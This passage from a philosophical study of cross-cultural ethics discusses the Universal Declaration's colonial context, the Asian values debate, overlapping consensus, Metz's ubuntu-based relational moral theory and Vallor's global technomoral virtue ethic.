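The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration on 10 December 1948, with 48 states in favour, none against and 8 abstaining. Only four of the 58 members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Most of the rest of the continent was under colonial rule, as were large parts of Asia and the Caribbean. Article 2 extends the declaration's rights to people in territories that did not govern themselves, but the charge of injustice is correct on this point because those people had no vote on the declaration.

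It is less clear what the absent peoples would have objected to. The British anti-colonialist Leonard Barnes predicted in his reply to UNESCO that a bill of rights drafted by colonised peoples would resemble those of other oppressed groups, with more emphasis on national independence and equality with the citizens of the ruling country. Later history supports his prediction. The Universal Declaration contains no right of peoples to self-determination, but after many colonies became independent, the United Nations put that right in the first article of both its 1966 human rights covenants.

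At the founding conference of the United Nations in 1945, the Filipino general Carlos Romulo asked whether the Allies' wartime promises of freedom were for only one side of the world. He complained that the powerful were withholding human rights from colonised peoples, whereas Herskovits feared that the powerful would impose human rights on them. Barnes noted, however, that colonial peoples used the slogans of liberty and equality partly to embarrass their rulers, so their use of this language does not prove that they accepted everything in it.

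Some of the states that could vote were uneasy too. United Nations records show that Egypt's delegate expressed reservations about the article on freedom to marry, and Afghanistan's reserved the right to bring certain articles into harmony with Muslim principles. These were real disagreements about content. South Africa's delegate had different objections, and questioned whether Article 1 should mention dignity. His government, which had just come to power promising apartheid, was among those that abstained. A state's objection to universal standards may therefore have little to do with protecting its people's traditions.

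### Asian values

By 1993 nearly all the former Asian colonies were independent, and their governments, at least, could speak for themselves. That spring Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. In the Bangkok Declaration they accepted that human rights are universal, but added that one must consider regional differences and historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They also stressed national sovereignty and objected to making development aid conditional on human rights.

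Some leaders went further than the declaration. Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, argued that East Asians put family and social order before the individual, and that this had served them well. Goodale describes an exchange between the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan and Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch. Kausikan said that the extent of people's rights depends on their historical experience. Neier conceded that traditions interpret rights differently, but dismissed the appeal to Asian values as a sophisticated excuse for authoritarian rule.

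The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a fuller reply in his essay "Human Rights and Asian Values" (1997). Well over half of humanity lives in Asia, and Sen denied that all these people share any distinctive values. Each Asian tradition also contains conflicting views. The Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts in favour of religious tolerance carved in stone in the third century BCE. In the 1590s the Mughal emperor Akbar defended people's freedom to choose their religion, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Confucius, whom the defenders of Asian values liked to cite, advised a student to tell a prince the truth even if it offended him. Sen thought Plato and Augustine were no less authoritarian than Confucius, and that one could construct illiberal "Western values" from their books in the same way.

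Sen also denied that governments have any special authority to interpret their people's culture. Asian non-governmental organisations had provided good evidence for this in Bangkok, where they met a few days before the official conference. They declared that universal human rights have roots in many cultures, and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate these rights, including women's rights. In 1994 Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident whom a military court had once sentenced to death, answered Lee and quoted Mencius against him.

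Sen's evidence refutes the claim that Asian tradition as such is hostile to freedom, but it does not show that these traditions already contained human rights. Ashoka's tolerance was a policy that he chose and a successor could end, whereas a subject can demand a right from an emperor. Sen's point about governments also applies to the delegates who adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. If officials in Bangkok could not speak for Asians, those delegates could not simply speak for their peoples either. Chang represented a Nationalist government that was losing a civil war, and in 1946 high-school students in Chongqing had marched to demand that it guarantee human rights. The declaration's fairness to different traditions therefore has to depend on whether people in those traditions have good reasons of their own to accept it, not on who adopted it.

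### The Global Ethic of 1993

In September of the same year, religious leaders at the Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago signed a "Declaration Toward a Global Ethic". Its main author was the Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng. Küng left out God so that Buddhists could sign, much as Chang had asked the drafters of Article 1 to do. The basic demand is that every human being should receive humane treatment, and the signatories linked it to the Golden Rule. They then committed themselves to four things:

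- non-violence and respect for life
- solidarity and a just economic order
- tolerance and truthfulness
- equal rights and partnership between men and women

The Global Ethic is closer to virtue ethics than the Universal Declaration is. Küng wanted agreement on personal attitudes as well as standards, and the signatories held that the world would not improve unless individuals changed inwardly. The four commitments correspond to old prohibitions on killing, stealing, lying and sexual misconduct, which appear in both the Ten Commandments and the Buddhist precepts for lay people, although these traditions have very different pictures of the universe.

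However, the agreement is on thin accounts. A Catholic bishop could sign the commitment to partnership between men and women even though his church ordains only men. The list has no separate commitment to *li* or to devotion to parents, so a Confucian might find it correct but rather empty. Sen's objection also applies, because religious leaders are no more entitled than governments to speak for everyone in their traditions.

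### Agreeing for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls explained how people can agree on norms without sharing a worldview. In what he called an "overlapping consensus", citizens with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side tolerated the other because it could not win. His test for telling the two apart was whether each side would keep to the terms if it became stronger.

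Roth thinks the drafters of the Universal Declaration were looking for an overlapping consensus, which he treats as an agreement between traditions that reasonable people could reach rather than one that already existed. Some of the states that voted for the declaration would clearly have failed Rawls's test. France promoted human rights at the United Nations while, as Tse points out, it used increasing violence in Algeria and Vietnam. Rawls developed the idea of overlapping consensus for citizens of a single democracy. For relations between peoples, he later proposed a shorter list of human rights that he thought decent but non-liberal societies could also accept.

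Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to the whole world in "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999). He argued that people might agree on norms of conduct while differing about the philosophy that justifies them and the legal forms that enforce them. His main example is reformist Buddhists in Thailand who drew on the teachings of the monk Buddhadasa. They hold that all people must take responsibility for their own enlightenment, and that the Buddhist commitment to non-violence requires governments to use as little coercion as possible. These beliefs lead them to support democracy and human rights without appealing to the dignity of the individual self, which would be hard to reconcile with the doctrine that there is no lasting self.

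Taylor did not think that traditions could always reach such a consensus unchanged. The Thai reformers criticised much of the ordinary Buddhism around them, and many traditions, including Western ones, have had to give up beliefs about the proper place of women. Chang had a similar idea, which he called "creative adjustment". As Roth explains it, people should accept that old habits need improvement and study other cultures for suggestions, but avoid hurried imitation. Taylor also thought that people should go on to learn each other's reasons, since agreement without mutual understanding is likely to be fragile.

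Gardner, in *Nature and Rights*, doubts that such agreements are of much use. Maritain thought that people with different philosophies could share practical conclusions, but Gardner replies that a right is not a practical conclusion, because it does not specify what to do in a particular case. The rule "Doctors must not experiment on unwilling patients" is fairly easy to apply, but the declaration's ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" might or might not cover tear gas, sleep deprivation or spanking a child. Article 26 gives parents the right to choose their children's education but also requires education to promote tolerance, so it does not settle what to do about parents who want to teach intolerance. Gardner thinks we can resolve such conflicts only with a shared view of human nature. MacIntyre likewise wrote that agreement on moral rules without shared foundations is only "a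 consensus of moral platitudes".

This objection raises the earlier problem of whether thin virtues can guide action, and it is partly right. But people often agree about cases while disagreeing about foundations. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with an American commission on medical research in the 1970s, reported that its members usually agreed on what researchers should be allowed to do in particular cases and began to differ when they explained why. The agreement of 1948 also had some definite content, since a state that accepts the declaration cannot consistently keep slaves, whatever its view of human nature. Gardner's criticism is most convincing where rights conflict and the traditions may rank them differently, as Wong would expect.

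### Rights as a fallback

Confucians may have a deeper reservation, that claiming rights damages the relationships they value most. On this view, if a father and son are discussing their entitlements, their relationship has already suffered. Confucius said that he could hear lawsuits as well as anyone, but that the important thing was to prevent them.

The Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan accepts this and still defends human rights on Confucian grounds. He compares them with rights in marriage. A loving couple rarely think about their legal rights, and a marriage in which they constantly did so would be a poor one. But if love fails and a husband beats his wife, she needs something to rely on other than his virtue. Chan argues that human rights are likewise a fallback, protecting people's interests when relationships break down, and not part of the ideal itself.

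In 1947, Lo had already described the problem this solves. In Chinese political thought, rulers were taught to care for the people as parents care for children, but the people were not taught to claim anything. Lo admitted that the people's welfare therefore depended on the goodwill of a ruling class that tended to exploit them, and he thought this explained why China had had so many revolutions. Chan appeals to that failure, which Confucians can recognise by their own standards, so his argument gives the kind of reason for change that MacIntyre's account of traditions allows.

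Role ethicists and other Confucians can object that rights meant only as a fallback still affect relationships when no one invokes them. A son who knows that he can sue may be quicker to see his father as an opponent. Chan can reply that a son without legal protection may stay silent out of fear, which isn't harmony either. His position also allows Confucians to keep the list of legal rights short and settle most disputes by mediation.

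| Tradition | Why people need protection from abuse | What its followers hope for beyond rights |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian liberalism | Every person has dignity as a free agent | Respect for each person's choices |
| Maritain's Catholicism | Natural law, which people can know without having a theory of it | Love of God and neighbour |
| Thai reformist Buddhism | Non-violence, and each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment | Compassion, and freedom from attachment |
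| Chan's Confucianism | Relationships and rulers sometimes fail | *Ren*, in relationships where nobody needs to claim a right |

### Imposing, persuading and taking up

People who call the spread of an ethic unjust often don't distinguish between imposing it, persuading others to accept it, and others adopting it on their own initiative. A colonial government that bans a ceremony imposes its ethic. Chang was trying to persuade his colleagues when he asked for "two-man-mindedness", and they were free to refuse. The students in Chongqing took up the language of human rights themselves and used it against their own government. More recently, Zhang's *The Idea of Human Dignity in Classical Chinese Philosophy* reconstructs Confucianism to develop an account of human dignity.

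Herskovits's argument counts heavily against imposing an ethic on people. But it is hard to see any injustice in persuading them, provided they can argue back and refuse. When people adopt an ethic themselves, the injustice would lie in stopping them, even in the name of protecting their tradition. Only people can suffer injustice, and those who leave a tradition because they found something better have not been wronged or harmed.

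Unequal power makes it harder to tell persuasion from imposition. Herskovits observed that "power carries its own conviction", and that colonised peoples were at first awed by their rulers and partly convinced of their superiority. Something similar may happen when a poor country adopts the values of the donors who pay for its schools. But Herskovits also noted that colonised peoples later re-examined both the new beliefs and the old. If people still accept an ethic once they have the power to reject it, it has a much better claim to be their own. Many former colonies wrote human rights into their constitutions after independence, which is some evidence of such acceptance, although their governments often ignored those rights.

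### Is agreement on norms enough for an ethic of character?

A prisoner whose guards never torture him is equally safe whether they refrain out of respect, compassion or fear of a court. Agreement on conclusions may therefore be enough for human rights. Virtue ethicists need more, because they also care about motives. Rawls's overlapping consensus comes closer to satisfying them than a truce does, since everyone has a moral reason to comply, though those reasons still differ.

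Different motives can also lead people to act differently. Suppose the prisoner goes on hunger strike. A doctor who acts from respect for his choices will probably let him refuse food, while one who acts mainly from compassion may want to feed him against his will. The two doctors agree completely about torture, but the norm they share does not settle whether to force-feed him. The more often such cases arise, the less an agreement on norms can replace an agreement on character.

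In Singapore, a 1995 law allows elderly parents who cannot support themselves to claim maintenance from their children. This is close to what Chan means by a fallback, and a liberal could support it as protection against poverty. Confucius would not have considered a son filial if he paid under such an order. In *Analects* 2.7 he complains that people think *xiao* (filial piety) means feeding one's parents, and says that without respect this is no different from feeding dogs and horses.

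Agreement on norms requires some shared traits of character. Chang could ask his colleagues to withdraw their amendments because he had shown the same restraint, and because they cared about treating him fairly. Rawls thought that citizens need certain political virtues, such as tolerance, civility and a sense of fairness, however much they disagree about the rest of the good life. These virtues are a small part of a shared ethic, and people can have them while remaining Confucians, Catholics or Buddhists.

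A court can order a son to support his mother, and a Buddhist, a Confucian and a liberal can all accept the order. The charge of injustice would be more serious if the state also required him to feel what Confucius thought a son should feel, because it would be imposing one tradition's account of virtue on him. The requirement probably wouldn't succeed either. Parents, teachers and friends have a better chance of changing how he feels, and they have to rely largely on example and persuasion.

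## Ubuntu, an African ethic offered to the world

Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who moved to South Africa in 1999, has developed a moral theory from *ubuntu*, a southern African ideal of humanness. He argues that Europeans and Americans have good reason to accept it, whereas the usual worry about a worldwide ethic is that a Western one would spread to Asia and Africa. Surveys of classic texts miss *ubuntu* because the peoples who share it have passed it on mainly through speech and practice.

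### Becoming a person

*Ubuntu* is a word in the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa. Other African languages have close equivalents, such as *hunhu* in Shona and *utu* in Swahili. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* quotes the saying that usually goes with it, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, or "a person is a person through other persons". The saying is partly a factual claim that nobody could become who they are without a community, and partly advice to become a real person by treating others well. Desmond Tutu, the Anglican archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, wrote that people with ubuntu are generous, hospitable, friendly, caring and compassionate, and share what they have.

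In this sense, being a person is an achievement, and some people achieve it more fully than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, the Zambian president Kenneth Kaunda praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person", which would sound odd as a compliment in English. The Akan of Ghana say that a cruel or selfish man "is not a person".

The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave a strong version of this idea in 1984. He argued that in African thought the community defines who is a person, that newborns are not yet persons, and that an individual can fail to become one. As evidence, he pointed out that English speakers call a baby "it", and that African societies mourn a child's death with much less ceremony than an old person's.

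Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, rejects both pieces of Menkiti's evidence. Akan has a single pronoun for a baby, an old man and a dog, so by Menkiti's reasoning old men would not be persons either. Akan parents hold back their grief for a dead child because they fear that too much mourning will make the mother infertile or prevent the child from being reborn. Gyekye concludes that people are persons from the start, and that what they achieve later is character and social status.

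Gyekye calls his own view moderate communitarianism. He agrees that people need a community to develop, as in the Akan proverb that a person is not a palm tree, complete in itself. He thinks they also have reason and a capacity for virtue, which the community nurtures but does not create. They can therefore question the community's values and reject some of them, and they have rights against it. *A Defence of Moderate Communitarianism* doubts that anyone holds the radical view that Gyekye attacks.

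Much of this dispute depends on two meanings of "person". Menkiti's view is plausible if the word is a term of praise, as it is in Gyekye's own Akan examples, since a baby has not yet had time to form a good character. That does not mean a baby or a selfish man lacks the protection other people have. A society can hold ubuntu as a demanding ideal of character and still give everyone the same basic rights.

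### From a saying to a principle

Metz wanted something more precise than a saying. In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), which Ukpokolo (2017) reprinted in revised form in *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*, he looked for a single principle of right action that would explain twelve moral judgements. Africans and Westerners accept six of these about equally, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to break promises for small gains. Metz thinks the other six are more common in Africa. They hold that it is wrong, other things being equal, to:

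- make political decisions without seeking consensus
- punish mainly for retribution and not for reconciliation
- create wealth mainly by competition
- distribute wealth mainly by individual rights and not by need
- ignore other people and break with communal customs
- fail to marry and have children

A study of a convent illustrates the fifth judgement. After finishing their chores and prayers, the German nuns went on knitting and sewing while the African nuns sat and talked. The Germans thought the Africans were not diligent enough, and the Africans thought the Germans cared more about practical matters than about people.

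Metz then tested six principles that he found in writings on African ethics.

| An action is right insofar as it... | Metz's verdict |
|---|---|
| Respects human life | Does not explain why lying is wrong when it endangers nobody |
| Promotes other people's well-being | Permits theft or racial discrimination that does more good than harm |
| Promotes well-being without violating rights | Gives little support to consensus and tradition, which are often inefficient |
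| Develops the agent's own social nature | Gives the wrong reason for helping people |
| Supports groups whose survival is under threat | Too narrow, since promises matter even when nobody is in danger |
| Produces harmony and reduces discord | The most promising, but vague |

Metz divided harmony into two parts to make the last principle less vague. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we" and work together for shared ends. They show solidarity when they care how the other person fares and help for that person's sake. Identity alone has little moral value, since members of the party that enforced apartheid also identified strongly with each other. As an example of solidarity without identity, Metz imagines two strangers in separate rooms. Each presses a button that brings the other a good meal, but neither knows who is sending their own. He thinks the best relationships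 combine both parts, as in a loving family or a friendship.

A principle that simply requires people to produce as much harmony as possible might permit a doctor to kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save three others, if the three would go on to have more good relationships than she would. Metz already saw in 2007 that the theory needed restrictions. In 2011 he argued that people have dignity because of their capacity for community, and that serious violations of human rights degrade this capacity. Metz (2022) states the theory most fully in *A Relational Moral Theory*, where people act rightly when they respect one another's capacity to identify with others and show them solidarity. A hermit has this capacity even if he never uses it, so on this version a doctor may not kill him for his organs.

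### Ubuntu and self-realisation

Metz's theory is not a virtue ethics, although he acknowledges that most philosophers who write about ubuntu interpret it as something close to one. They think people should develop their own humanity and can do so only through good relationships, a view that resembles Aristotle's account of flourishing.

Metz raises two objections to the self-realisation theory. Suppose a man will die without a new kidney and nobody will give him one. He can develop his social nature for many more years only if he stays alive, so the theory seems to allow him to kill someone for a kidney. A defender can answer the first objection by adding a rule against violating rights. The deeper objection is that, under the theory, a woman's basic reason to help her neighbour is that helping will make her a better person. Metz thinks a better reason is that it will be good for the neighbour.

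This is a fair criticism of any theory that derives every duty from the agent's own good. Aristotelians can reply that flourishing explains why goodwill between friends is a virtue, but a good friend's reason to help is the other's need. Metz accepts that self-realisation theorists can allow such motives. He objects only to what they treat as the basic justification, but an Aristotelian may doubt that one kind of fact has to justify everything.

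Metz's view of character narrows the disagreement further. *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (Metz, 2025) discusses a peacekeeper who shoots attackers to save a woman they are trying to kill because of her ethnicity. In Metz's view, the peacekeeper acts rightly even if he feels nothing, but he may also be a better person if anger at the attackers partly motivates him. Metz treats virtue as a separate subject from right action, and he accepts that, as a matter of virtue, people should develop their humanity.

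*Ethics in Africa and in Aristotle* (Metz, 2012) contrasts African accounts of virtue, which are entirely about how people treat others, with Aristotle's, which also includes temperance and knowledge. *Aristotle in Africa* (Giddy, 2025) argues that the Aristotelian tradition is in tune with traditional African philosophy.

### Amnesty after apartheid

Tutu's commission is the best-known application of ubuntu. It could grant amnesty to people who confessed fully to politically motivated crimes under apartheid. Metz's 2007 principle gives no reason to punish people merely because they deserve it, so the choice of response depends on what will best restore relations between the offender, the victims and the community. A policeman who tells a family how their son died, and is ashamed of it, has begun to treat them as people who belong with him. If he confesses only to stay out of prison, the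 case for his amnesty depends instead on whether the truth helps everyone else. Metz's later principle, which requires respect for people's capacity to relate to others, leaves more room for punishment because it can permit harsh treatment of those who have badly misused that capacity.

An Aristotelian would start from justice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a judge corrects a wrong by taking away the offender's unfair gain and restoring equality between the parties, and an amnesty omits this correction. But Aristotle also wrote that friendship seems to hold cities together, and that lawgivers care more about it than about justice. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work by Aristotle or his school, praises Athens for its amnesty after the civil war of 403 BC. That amnesty excluded the leaders of the defeated oligarchy unless they answered publicly for their conduct.

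The two approaches could therefore support similar policies, though an Aristotelian would probably be harder on those who gave the orders. They differ most over an unrepentant killer whose punishment would repair no relationship. The Aristotelian still has a reason to punish him, but the 2007 principle provides none.

### Why people elsewhere might accept it

Metz writes that his principle is "not meant to be only for Africans". He thinks the main Western theories of the last two centuries mistakenly base morality on something within the individual, such as pleasure or autonomy, and so have trouble explaining several things that most Westerners believe. One is that animals matter for their own sake, but less than human beings. Another is that people owe more to those close to them. For example, Metz thinks a father may sometimes replace his son's worn-out shoes before buying a farming tool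 for a stranger abroad who needs it more. His theory explains this by the relationship father and son already have.

The argument appeals to beliefs that its audience already holds, so a reader in Oslo can assess it without deferring to African tradition. MacIntyre thought one tradition could learn from another in much the same way. However, Metz originally chose the principle partly because it supports the six judgements that are more common in Africa. Readers who see nothing wrong in staying single and childless have some reason to reject a principle that implies it is wrong. Relational ethics is also not uniquely African, and Metz mentions Confucianism and the Western ethics of care as other examples.

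### Whose ubuntu is it?

Metz draws on ideas from peoples as far apart as the Zulu, the Maasai and the Akan, and critics suspect that no single principle can represent them all. He replies that he is describing tendencies. He calls a value "African" if it has long been prominent across much of sub-Saharan Africa and less so elsewhere, even if some Africans reject it and some Europeans hold it. He adds that there is no single African ethic and that he is building a theory, not reporting what any people believes.

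The lack of a canonical text makes such a theory hard to check. Anyone who doubts a claim about Confucius can look up the passage in the *Analects*, but the evidence for ubuntu consists of proverbs, interviews, anthropologists' reports and the work of modern philosophers, many of whom write in English. Some of the best-known interpreters were also politicians, such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Léopold Senghor of Senegal, who both presented traditional communal life as a forerunner of the socialism they favoured. Proverbs alone don't settle much either. The Akan say that one tree does not make a forest, which could mean that individuals need a community or that a community is nothing more than its individuals. Gyekye considers the proverb and its limits, and decides the question by argument.

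Futter (2016), in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, thinks Metz has misunderstood what kind of word "ubuntu" is. He imagines a visitor to ancient Sparta who uses Metz's method, collecting Spartan judgements about honouring parents, marrying and not stealing, and trying to base them all on *sōphrosunē*, the Greek virtue of moderation. A Spartan would object that theft is a matter of justice, that the visitor has forgotten courage, and that Spartans do not think in terms of "right action". Futter suggests that ubuntu may likewise be one virtue among several, the chief virtue, or a word for virtue as a whole. When the researcher Christian Gade asked black South Africans about ubuntu, they mentioned kindness, forgiveness, empathy and compassion. Turning such a word into a principle could produce a theory in which neither Africans nor Westerners recognise themselves.

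Futter seems right about the word. In *The Virtues of African Ethics*, Metz (2014) himself describes African moral thought as characteristically centred on virtue. Metz can answer that he set virtue aside deliberately, and that a theory can be good without being a faithful translation. But then the theory has to rest on his arguments, and it gets little authority from the tradition.

Futter supports an earlier objection by the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose to Metz's reliance on analytic philosophy, the style of precise principles and test cases that dominates English-speaking universities. Metz's decision to leave out ancestors raises a similar worry. Many Africans believe that wise members of a clan live on after death and guide it, but Metz avoids claims that philosophers elsewhere could not accept. *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory* defends this as a deliberate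 choice that does not make such beliefs irrelevant to African morality. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, questions in what sense the theory is African.

Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, makes the most serious charge against Metz, that of cultural imperialism. He argues that when Metz forbids the doctor to harvest the patient's organs, Metz is correcting ubuntu by the standards of Western liberalism, as if an African ethic had to meet those standards to be respectable. Etieyibo thinks a truly communal theory may permit the killing. He builds on Oyowe, who objects that Metz now has two basic values, communal harmony and individual rights, which can conflict.

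Metz replies that no people has worked out everything about right and wrong, so each can learn from the others. He rejects the sexism in some African traditions, for example, and has written that the West should become less Western. He says that calling this imperialism wrongly suggests force in one direction. Gyekye's work supports him on rights, since it connects them with an Akan saying that all people are children of God. It would also be strange if a theory had to permit killing an innocent patient to count as African, when most Africans would condemn the doctor. Oyowe's point is harder to dismiss. Metz can base both values on the capacity for community, but then harmony is no longer the highest good, which it was for Tutu.

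### Harmony and the people who disturb it

Consensus can protect dissenters, because a majority cannot simply outvote them, but it can also put heavy pressure on the last person who disagrees. An ethic of reconciliation also places a heavy burden on victims' families. Steve Biko, an anti-apartheid leader who died in police custody in 1977, predicted that Africa's great gift would be "giving the world a more human face". In 1996 his widow and other relatives of apartheid's victims challenged the amnesty law in court because it took away their right to see the killers prosecuted, but they lost.

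Metz's main reply is that a duty to relate to others does not permit anyone to enforce it. A hermit may be wrong to withdraw from society, but he may also have a right to do so. Metz adds that people may have duties to themselves, which could sometimes justify withdrawing.

This protects dissenters from force, but communities can press people to conform in other ways. According to Gyekye, the Akan judge people partly by whether they marry and bring up children, and may call someone who falls short a "useless person". A gay man or a woman who does not want children could suffer badly from such a judgement even if no one violated their rights. Metz's principle offers some help, since such contempt is hardly solidarity. Gyekye offers more, because he expects individuals to question their community's values and sometimes to change them.

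### Power to be heard

An ethic's local origin cannot make it unjust to offer it abroad. If a philosopher in Pretoria may fairly try to persuade people in Oslo that relationships matter more than they thought, an Aristotelian may fairly argue for Aristotle's ethics in Pretoria.

The two offers still differ in how likely people are to listen. Metz thinks that most philosophers outside Africa know little about its moral thought except that it is "communitarian", while students in African universities have long read Plato and Kant. Metz, an American who describes himself as an outsider, published *A Relational Moral Theory* with Oxford University Press. He admits that he does not know any indigenous African language well, and hopes that African readers will use their better knowledge to correct and extend his work. But many of the people who know ubuntu best have never written a journal article,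 and those who do usually have to write in English for Western-trained readers.

Those readers also influence what the offer contains. Metz's rule against disputed metaphysics excludes Aquinas's God as well as African ancestors, so it is not aimed at Africa. But it suits secular philosophers better than many of the people whose ideal he is developing. The exchange would be fairer if philosophers who grew up speaking Zulu or Akan had as good a chance of being heard internationally on their own versions of ubuntu, including versions that keep the ancestors.

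## Vallor's proposal for a global virtue ethic

Metz developed his theory from the ideals of one region and then offered it to everyone, whereas the American philosopher Shannon Vallor draws on three traditions. Her book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) uses Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ideas to construct what she calls a "global technomoral virtue ethic". In her sense, a choice is technomoral if it depends on what our technology allows us to do. The bow and arrow, for instance, let people kill a rival from a safe distance, so they had to work out when that was acceptable.

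### Why global, and why virtues?

Vallor's case for a global ethic starts from the power countries have to affect one another. Factories and farms in one country can damage oceans that every country depends on, and research decisions in one place can determine whether people elsewhere get vaccines. No society can solve such problems alone, but the societies that have to cooperate disagree about how to live. In the book's introduction, Vallor (2016) calls a plurality of ethical outlooks "both inevitable and desirable", but thinks people still need a common framework for deliberating together and the habits that make it work.

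This argument is based on the need for a shared ethic, so it does not assume that the traditions already agree. But cooperation may require less than that. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. They shared a norm and a timetable without sharing an account of good character. Vallor could reply that the negotiators needed honesty, patience and a sense of fairness, as Chang and his colleagues did when they drafted the Universal Declaration. That is probably true, but it supports only a short list of virtues for people who have to work together, rather than a complete ethics.

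Vallor prefers virtues to rules and forecasts because of what she calls "acute technosocial opacity", by which she means that technology now changes society faster than anyone can understand or predict. Kant asked people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Vallor asks how a Kantian could decide whether to will a world in which devices record everything people do, without knowing who would control the recordings. Utilitarians would have to estimate the effects of technologies that are still being invented. Mill admitted that utilitarians rely on centuries of experience of what makes people happy, and Vallor doubts how much of that experience still applies. She concludes that we need people who can judge well in situations nobody foresaw.

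The contrast is somewhat unfair. A Kantian needs no forecast to condemn lying about what a device records, and a utilitarian can act on rough probabilities, as doctors do. Rapid change is also a problem for virtue ethics. Vallor notes that Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could expect the next generation to face much the same moral challenges as they did. The philosopher Howard Curzer added that if life changes too quickly, people may not be able to form stable moral habits. Vallor (2017), in a reply to critics also titled *Technology and the Virtues*, calls this a legitimate concern. She suggests that people will need to practise improvising, and that societies may have to limit how often new technology disrupts their lives. Virtue ethics therefore has a modest advantage, because honesty is still useful in a new situation where a forecast about the old one may not be.

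Technology also bears on the charge of injustice, because it already spreads values. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, describes how Western designers build their own values into communication systems, and calls the result "computer-mediated colonization". In Australia, designers' assumption that information should be open to everyone conflicted with the customs of the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples, who keep some knowledge secret and do not speak the names of the dead. Anyone who adopts such a system also adopts some of its designers' values, although nobody has argued for them. An ethic that a philosopher sets out in a book is easier to criticise and refuse. Users still have some choice, however. Ess reports that young people in Kuwait used chatrooms to talk to the opposite sex without a chaperone, while users there and in neighbouring countries rejected the consumerism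 that came with the internet.

### Four commitments and seven elements

Vallor does not begin by comparing lists of virtues. She asks what the three traditions have in common as virtue ethics, and finds four commitments:

1. an idea of the highest good for human beings
2. an idea of virtues as states of character that people develop over time and that exemplary people display
3. a practical method by which people can improve their own character
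4. a general picture of human nature

Damien Williams's review, *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018), explains that the four commitments are thin concepts, each only the "skeleton of an idea". Together they outline a whole ethics, whereas each of Nussbaum's thin accounts describes a single virtue. Like Slingerland's parallels between Aristotle and the *Analects*, they are points of agreement about structure. *Eudaimonia*, the *dao* and nirvana can each serve as the highest good, so people can accept all four commitments and still disagree about how to live.

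The fourth commitment may also be less secure than it looks. Curzer pointed out that genetic or mechanical enhancement could change people so much that the psychology all three traditions rely on would no longer exist. Vallor agrees that this is a real danger.

She then divides moral self-cultivation into seven elements. The descriptions below follow a summary on LessWrong, *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*.

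| Element | What a person does |
|---|---|
| Moral habituation | Practises good conduct, guided by exemplars, until it becomes easier and even enjoyable |
| Relational understanding | Judges as somebody's child, friend or colleague, and not as an impartial observer |
| Reflective self-examination | Compares daily conduct with ideals and corrects particular faults |
| Intentional self-direction | Takes responsibility for their own character and sincerely wants to improve it |
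| Moral attention | Notices which facts of a situation matter morally, and understands why |
| Prudential judgement | Chooses well among the available means to a good end |
| Appropriate extension of moral concern | Cares about the right beings, at the right time and to the right degree |

Benjamin Huff, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2017, thinks Vallor presents good evidence for all seven elements in each tradition. The traditions treat these elements differently, as in the case of moral attention.

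Aristotle wrote that decisions about particular cases rest with perception. Two people may know the same principles about anger, but only one may see that a remark was a clumsy joke and not an insult. Vallor values this idea but calls Aristotle "damnably inattentive" to suffering and vulnerability.

Mencius tells a story about King Xuan of Qi, who saw an ox on its way to sacrifice. The king could not bear its frightened look and ordered his servants to use a sheep instead. Mencius explains that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. He then asks why the king's kindness reaches animals but not his own people. For Mencius, attention begins with whoever is in front of us, and we have to extend it to others.

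Buddhists have developed exercises for training attention. In a Mahāyāna meditation called "exchanging self and others", people imagine the world from another being's point of view. Vallor thinks classical virtue ethicists said too little about how to develop moral attention, and hopes people will adapt such exercises to new objects, such as an ocean or a climate. Humans did not evolve to notice the fragility of these things, because until recently they could not knowingly endanger them.

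Suppose a family is considering a robot to feed and wash an elderly father. An Aristotelian might notice that the children would lose the chance to practise generosity. A Confucian might first notice that the son would not be there, and recall Confucius's complaint about children who merely feed their parents. A Buddhist might notice the father's fear and the exhaustion of the paid carer, who is not related to the family. Each could learn something from the others. They agree that attention matters, but that is not enough to decide whether to buy the robot.

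### The twelve virtues

Vallor lists twelve virtues. Courage, justice, honesty, self-control, humility and magnanimity appear in older lists. Care, empathy and civility are ways of responding to other people. Flexibility helps people cope with unstable conditions, and perspective lets them see particular events as parts of a moral whole. Technomoral wisdom unites the other eleven. For each virtue, she consults the three traditions and then asks what it requires of people living with present-day technology. She regards the virtues as adaptations of existing human capacities and expects others to revise the list.

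Vallor includes both humility and magnanimity, which conflicted in the dispute between Aristotle and Christianity. She defines humility as recognising the limits of our technological knowledge and power. It lies between blind faith in new technology and equally blind pessimism about it. Magnanimity, for her, is a well-earned moral ambition that rises above petty quarrels. She can keep both because, as in Aquinas's solution, they concern different things. However, this avoids the old dispute rather than settling it, because her definitions leave out both the sinner's lowliness before God and the great-souled man's claim to honour.

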